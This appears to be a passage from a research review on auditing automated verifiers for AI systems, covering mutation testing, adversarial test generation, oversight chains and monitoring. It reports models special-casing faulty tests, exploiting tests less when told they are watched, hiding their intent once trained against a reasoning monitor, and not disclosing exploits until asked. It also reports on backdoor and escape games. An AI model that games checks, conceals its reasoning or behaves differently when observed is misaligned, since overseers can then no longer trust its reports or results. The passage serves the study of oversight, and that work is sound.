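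*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the short problems on current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. All of Sonnet's passes came from tasks with one wrong expected value, of which it passed 43%. We can't infer a trend from GPT-5's results on similar tasks, because Ghosh's models had tools and three submissions, whereas GPT-5 had no tools and up to ten submissions.

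The models usually didn't need many attempts. In 16 of the 55 cases across the three models, the model wrote a special case for the faulty test into its first version of the code, before running any tests. A longer run of failures didn't make exploitation more likely. Limiting retries would have prevented little of the exploitation, because a system that can read the tests doesn't need to find their gaps by trial and error.

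An AI judge caught all 55 cases and flagged 5 of 202 honest solutions, while a set of fixed rules caught 27 of the 55. But these programs were short. In Zhong and colleagues' study, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of exploitation on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where changes could span several files. The monitors sometimes accepted an agent's explanation that its change kept the software compatible with older versions.

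### Writing mutants with sight of the tests

One response is to design faults that target the verifier's gaps, as the system might, instead of planting them blindly. SWE-ABS and PROBE did this by writing mutants meant to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much seeing the tests helps language models write faults that pass them. They gave the models a correct solution to a short exercise and asked for a subtle fault, with or without showing them the original tests. A mutant counted as a success if it passed those tests but failed at least one of EvalPlus's additional ones.

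| Fault writer | Successes on 164 HumanEval exercises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 144 (88%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 20 (12%) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with the tests | 52 (32%) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, without the tests | 9 (5%) |

A conventional mutation tool succeeded with only 4.4% of its mutants. The faults written with access to the tests were in places the original tests didn't check. They weren't noticeably subtler than the other faults, since a similar share of the additional tests caught them. When Gemini could try up to three times and was told why its mutants had failed, its success rate without access to the tests rose to 84%, so feedback can largely make up for not seeing the tests.

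Gemini's mutants also exposed gaps in the tests that served as the oracle. In two sets of exercises, Kiele and colleagues examined 65 of its mutants that had passed even the additional tests. One researcher judged 49 of them to be real faults, 9 to be equivalent and 7 to be impossible to settle from the task description.

Given these results, killing every mutant from a weak or blind fault writer is little evidence that a test suite will catch a system that searches for gaps. The evidence is stronger if an informed fault writer makes many attempts and none of its faults survive, but only for systems that search about as well as the fault writer does. The auditor should therefore report which model wrote the faults, what it could see and how many attempts it had. These exercises averaged only three to eight original tests, so a larger test suite might well be harder to evade.

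### Improving tests and mutants in turn

A single round of informed mutants doesn't show whether the repaired verifier has new gaps. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, which repeats the process with two language model agents. One agent writes tests, and the other writes mutants that the current tests miss. The first agent then tries to kill the surviving mutants, and the second looks for new gaps. AdverTest resembles Code Defenders, an educational game in which one team of students writes mutants and another writes tests to catch them.

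On Java projects with real bugs, AdverTest's fault detection rate was 8.56% higher than that of the best earlier method based on language models and 50.2% higher than that of EvoSuite, an older automatic tool. It also detected 11 of 12 Python bugs. But these were ordinary bugs made by developers, so the results don't show how well the tests would work against a system trained to pass them.

AdverTest also limits each mutant to one line, on the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. That assumption is doubtful when a program is optimised to pass the tests, because the result could be a program that recognises the test inputs and does nothing useful otherwise, which isn't a combination of small slips in a correct program.

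The alternation can stop because the verifier has no gaps left or because the fault writer can't produce new kinds of faults, and the mutation score is the same either way. If one model plays both roles, it may never plant the faults it fails to test for. An outside fault writer, or a person with time to look for gaps, can help show which explanation is right. Someone also has to check the original program, because Chang and colleagues treat it as correct throughout.

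### Faults that nobody has trained on

Even a strong fault writer is less useful once developers have tuned the verifier on its mutants. An auditor can hold back whole mutation operators, so that neither the developers nor the system in training is exposed to those kinds of fault. If developers tune an AI judge on invented facts and arithmetic slips, for example, the auditor can score it on omissions and swapped names. A judge that has learned to recognise only the training faults will do badly on the new ones.

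Verifiers often do much worse on examples they weren't tuned on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an AI judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning and 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Ghosh used a rule that looked for test values copied into a solution, and decided in advance that it should catch 80% of exploitation. It caught 20 of 44 held-out cases.

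Holding back mutation operators is easier for the fault writer than searching for gaps in the verifier, because the mutants don't have to evade it. But whoever invented the operators still had to think of both the training faults and the held-back ones, and optimisation may produce an error that belongs to neither group.

An auditor can build a fresh sealed set from errors in the system's own work that the verifier accepted. The auditor should keep the original set fixed to detect changes in the verifier, and add a newer set as the system changes. To find the errors for the newer set, the auditor needs an oracle better than the verifier, such as experts with plenty of time or a much larger set of tests. The auditor doesn't need a strong fault writer, because the system supplies the faults.

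An auditor should check answers that the verifier accepted only after many attempts because, by the retry arithmetic, errors are likely to be more common among them. Finding three errors takes about 240 thorough checks on average if 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong, but about 22 if 14% are. Coverage may also help auditors choose what to check. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of overfitting, the generated tests covered all the changed lines of the median good patch but less than 80% of those in the median overfitted one. The fresh set will still lag behind the system because it contains only errors that somebody has already found.

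### When the system outgrows its overseer

A strong fault writer may not be available if the system under evaluation is more capable than every model its developers trust. In Engels and colleagues' chess-style ratings, an overseer with rating G in a particular game beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

General ability affects each rating, but the size of the effect differs between games and between the two sides. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge. In the game where attackers hide backdoors in code, the attackers' ratings rose steeply with ability, while the overseers' hardly rose.

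Stronger models had an advantage as attackers because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked and passed the tests. Overseers were no less likely to notice these backdoors than working ones from weaker models, which is somewhat reassuring. Similarly, Kiele and colleagues' weaker fault writers produced more mutants that failed to run or that the original tests caught. Researchers asked the models in both experiments to plant faults, so the results do not rule out that a system trained for a long time against one verifier could learn to hide its errors better.

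In Engels and colleagues' chain of overseers, each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability, and each point of ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Adding one intermediate model reduces this to 6%, because both steps must succeed. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds 58% of the time, and a four-step chain 52%. A chain helps only if its steps are easy enough to make up for the added chances of failure.

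At the same 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues also estimated low success rates for their other two games, with 13.5% for Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent, and 9.4% for a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer. Role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, so the second figure is weak evidence about real escapes.

An auditor can apply the same reasoning by having fault writers of increasing ability attack one verifier. If the share of faults the verifier misses rises steeply with ability, the verifier probably won't be reliable against a stronger system. The developers can also use a copy of the system as the fault writer, which removes the gap in ability but assumes the copy does its best. A system that benefited from the verifier's weaknesses might not reveal them.

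### When the system recognises a test

Planted faults test how a verifier responds to a given piece of work, but they don't measure how often a system produces such work. Suppose a system exploits its tests in 20% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as an evaluation. A verifier that catches every planted case of exploitation would correctly report 1% in the evaluation, and its mutation score would not reveal the 20% rate in real tasks.

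Ghosh's experiment shows that a model's behavior can depend strongly on whether it expects scrutiny. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on the same 60 impossible tasks with different sentences added to its instructions.

| What the added sentence told the model | Tasks on which it exploited the tests |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
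| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The sentences didn't measurably reduce the number of ordinary tasks the model solved. The last one shows that a plain instruction can work without mentioning monitoring, so the threat of detection isn't the only possible explanation.

Only one of the 570 records without a monitoring notice contained a remark that the task was a test. This is weak evidence that the models didn't recognise the tests, because the records left out their private reasoning and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text. When asked afterwards for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of exploitation. Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 instances before being asked. Asking for a report takes little effort, but it helps only as long as the models answer honestly.

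Reading a model's reasoning may reveal more, provided developers don't train the model to satisfy whoever reads it. Ghosh cites an earlier experiment in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of exploitation, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. When trained too much against the monitor, the model learned to hide its intention and kept exploiting the tests.

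To find out how a system behaves when it isn't being evaluated, someone has to examine a random sample of its real work without signaling to the system which tasks are in the sample. Developers could instead monitor all real work and truthfully tell the system so, which would make real use more like the test. They can then plant faults to check whether the monitor would catch misconduct in real work, but they have to measure the rate of misconduct from the work itself.
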